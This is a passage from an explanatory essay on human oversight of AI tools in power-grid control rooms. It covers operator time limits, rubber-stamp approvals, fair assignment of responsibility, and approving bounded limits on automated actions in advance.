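An operator's freedom to refuse a remedy also depends on having an alternative. Suppose an operator distrusts the only remedy available, and the line will trip in five minutes if nobody acts. Pressing a "reject" button would leave the operator with an overloaded line and less than five minutes to find another remedy. The company could make refusal practical by keeping a simpler remedy ready, such as a plan that operators studied the day before.

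Operators may also fear the consequences of a costly decision. After the 2003 blackout, the US-Canadian task force recommended liability protection for those who cut demand under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to affirm that such cuts are not a sign of operator failure. A company could apply the same principle to rejected recommendations. If an operator rejects a sound recommendation for a good reason, and the company has to pay a power station as a result, managers should not treat the cost as proof of a mistake.

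An operator who has time for one check may not have time for all of them. Suppose a tool sends 20 recommendations during a 12-hour shift and each takes six minutes to check. The operator spends two hours on them. If the company then extends the tool to more substations and the number rises to 120, proper checks would take 120 × 6 = 720 minutes, the entire shift, with no time for phone calls, outages or a break. The operator has to shorten the checks, and if the tool is right 99% of the time, nearly all the shortened checks will appear to have worked. The procedure still requires the operator's approval, but the operator now gives it routinely, without a proper check.

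A simulator test that includes a few bad recommendations is a more reliable way to find out whether operators check recommendations before approving them than counting refusals or tracking how they review each one. If a tool is right 99% of the time, a careful operator should approve about 99% of its recommendations, but so would someone who refused 1% at random without reading any. A TSO could also look at how long operators spend on each recommendation and which evidence they open, but an expert may recognise a familiar plan in seconds.

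### Who is responsible for a decision nobody could check?

A routine approval can also put the blame in the wrong place. In the earlier example with eight minutes to decide, the operator had four minutes for a check that needed six. Suppose the operator approves the plan anyway, and it fails because it relies on a breaker that a field crew had reported as faulty. The log shows the operator's name and the time of approval. Unless the company records more, the log will not show that the crew's report was on another screen, or that refusing the plan would have left no workable remedy.

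An investigator who relied on this log might blame the operator, even though the company had designed a check nobody could complete. The company would also have little reason to fix the procedure if its records kept making individuals look at fault. A fairer record would include how much time the operator had, what evidence was displayed and what alternatives were available.

This does not excuse every bad approval. An operator who had 20 minutes, knew about the crew's report and ignored it would bear some responsibility. But responsibility should depend on what the person could reasonably have assessed, not on whose name the software attached to the decision.

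### Does a person have to approve each action?

For some functions, requiring human approval would make the grid less safe. An operator asked to approve each relay action, for example, would delay the response without adding a useful check. People still control such equipment, but they do so beforehand, when engineers choose and test the settings.

North American grids already use this approach for more complicated responses. A remedial action scheme is an automatic system that detects predefined conditions and responds, for example by disconnecting a power station or cutting demand. Under NERC's standard PRC-012, the reliability coordinator must review and approve a new scheme before it enters service. Planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years, and the companies responsible for it must analyse every occasion when it operates or fails to operate when it should. People therefore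 review the scheme before and after it acts, when they have time.

AI complicates this arrangement because it may find a remedy that no reviewer has seen. People can instead approve the limits within which it may act. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar option for railways, in which AI reschedules trains automatically while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. For a grid, a TSO might allow an AI to relieve congestion under these conditions:

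- It may switch couplers at four named substations, but may not change any power station's output.
- Every intermediate layout must pass a contingency analysis based on measurements less than a minute old.
- It may not switch anything near a maintenance crew.
- Its permission expires at the end of the shift, and the operator can withdraw it sooner.

Reviewers must now decide whether every action within the limits would be acceptable. If each of the four substations has two possible layouts, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and engineers can study all of them under many forecasts. With 20 substations there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, which is too many to examine individually. Reviewers would have to rely much more on the automatic contingency analysis, which assumes that the grid model is right. Narrow limits are therefore easier to approve responsibly, though they may exclude the best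 remedy.

Advance approval can give operators time for the cases that need them. Suppose that 114 of the 120 actions on the busy shift fall within the limits and the AI refers the other six to the operator. At six minutes each, those six checks take 36 minutes. If reviewing the limits takes an hour, people spend 96 minutes on checks instead of 720. However, one badly chosen limit could affect all 114 actions the AI takes alone.

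| | Approve each action | Approve limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What people check | One action in current conditions | A range of actions in possible conditions |
| Main weakness | Too little time, or routine clicking | A situation the reviewers did not foresee |
| Who should answer for the check | The operator, if a proper check was possible | Those who approved the limits, and the company |
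| Best suited to | Infrequent decisions with time to investigate | Fast or frequent actions with well-understood effects |

Advance approval appears compatible with Article 14, which requires oversight suited to the system's risks and autonomy but not a person's approval of each action. Overseers would still need to be able to intervene and stop the system. It is less clear whether this arrangement would satisfy NERC's recommendation that the operator have the final input. A company could argue that the operator gives that input by granting permission at the start of the shift, but this is convincing only if the operator understands the limits of that permission and can narrow or withdraw it.

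Renewing the limits can also become a routine click. An operator who finds yesterday's permission already filled in may confirm it without noticing that a crew has started work nearby. The company could have a day-ahead engineer check the limits against the outage schedule and highlight what has changed. It could also let the permission lapse if nobody renews it, but operators would then need enough time and practice to manage the congestion themselves.
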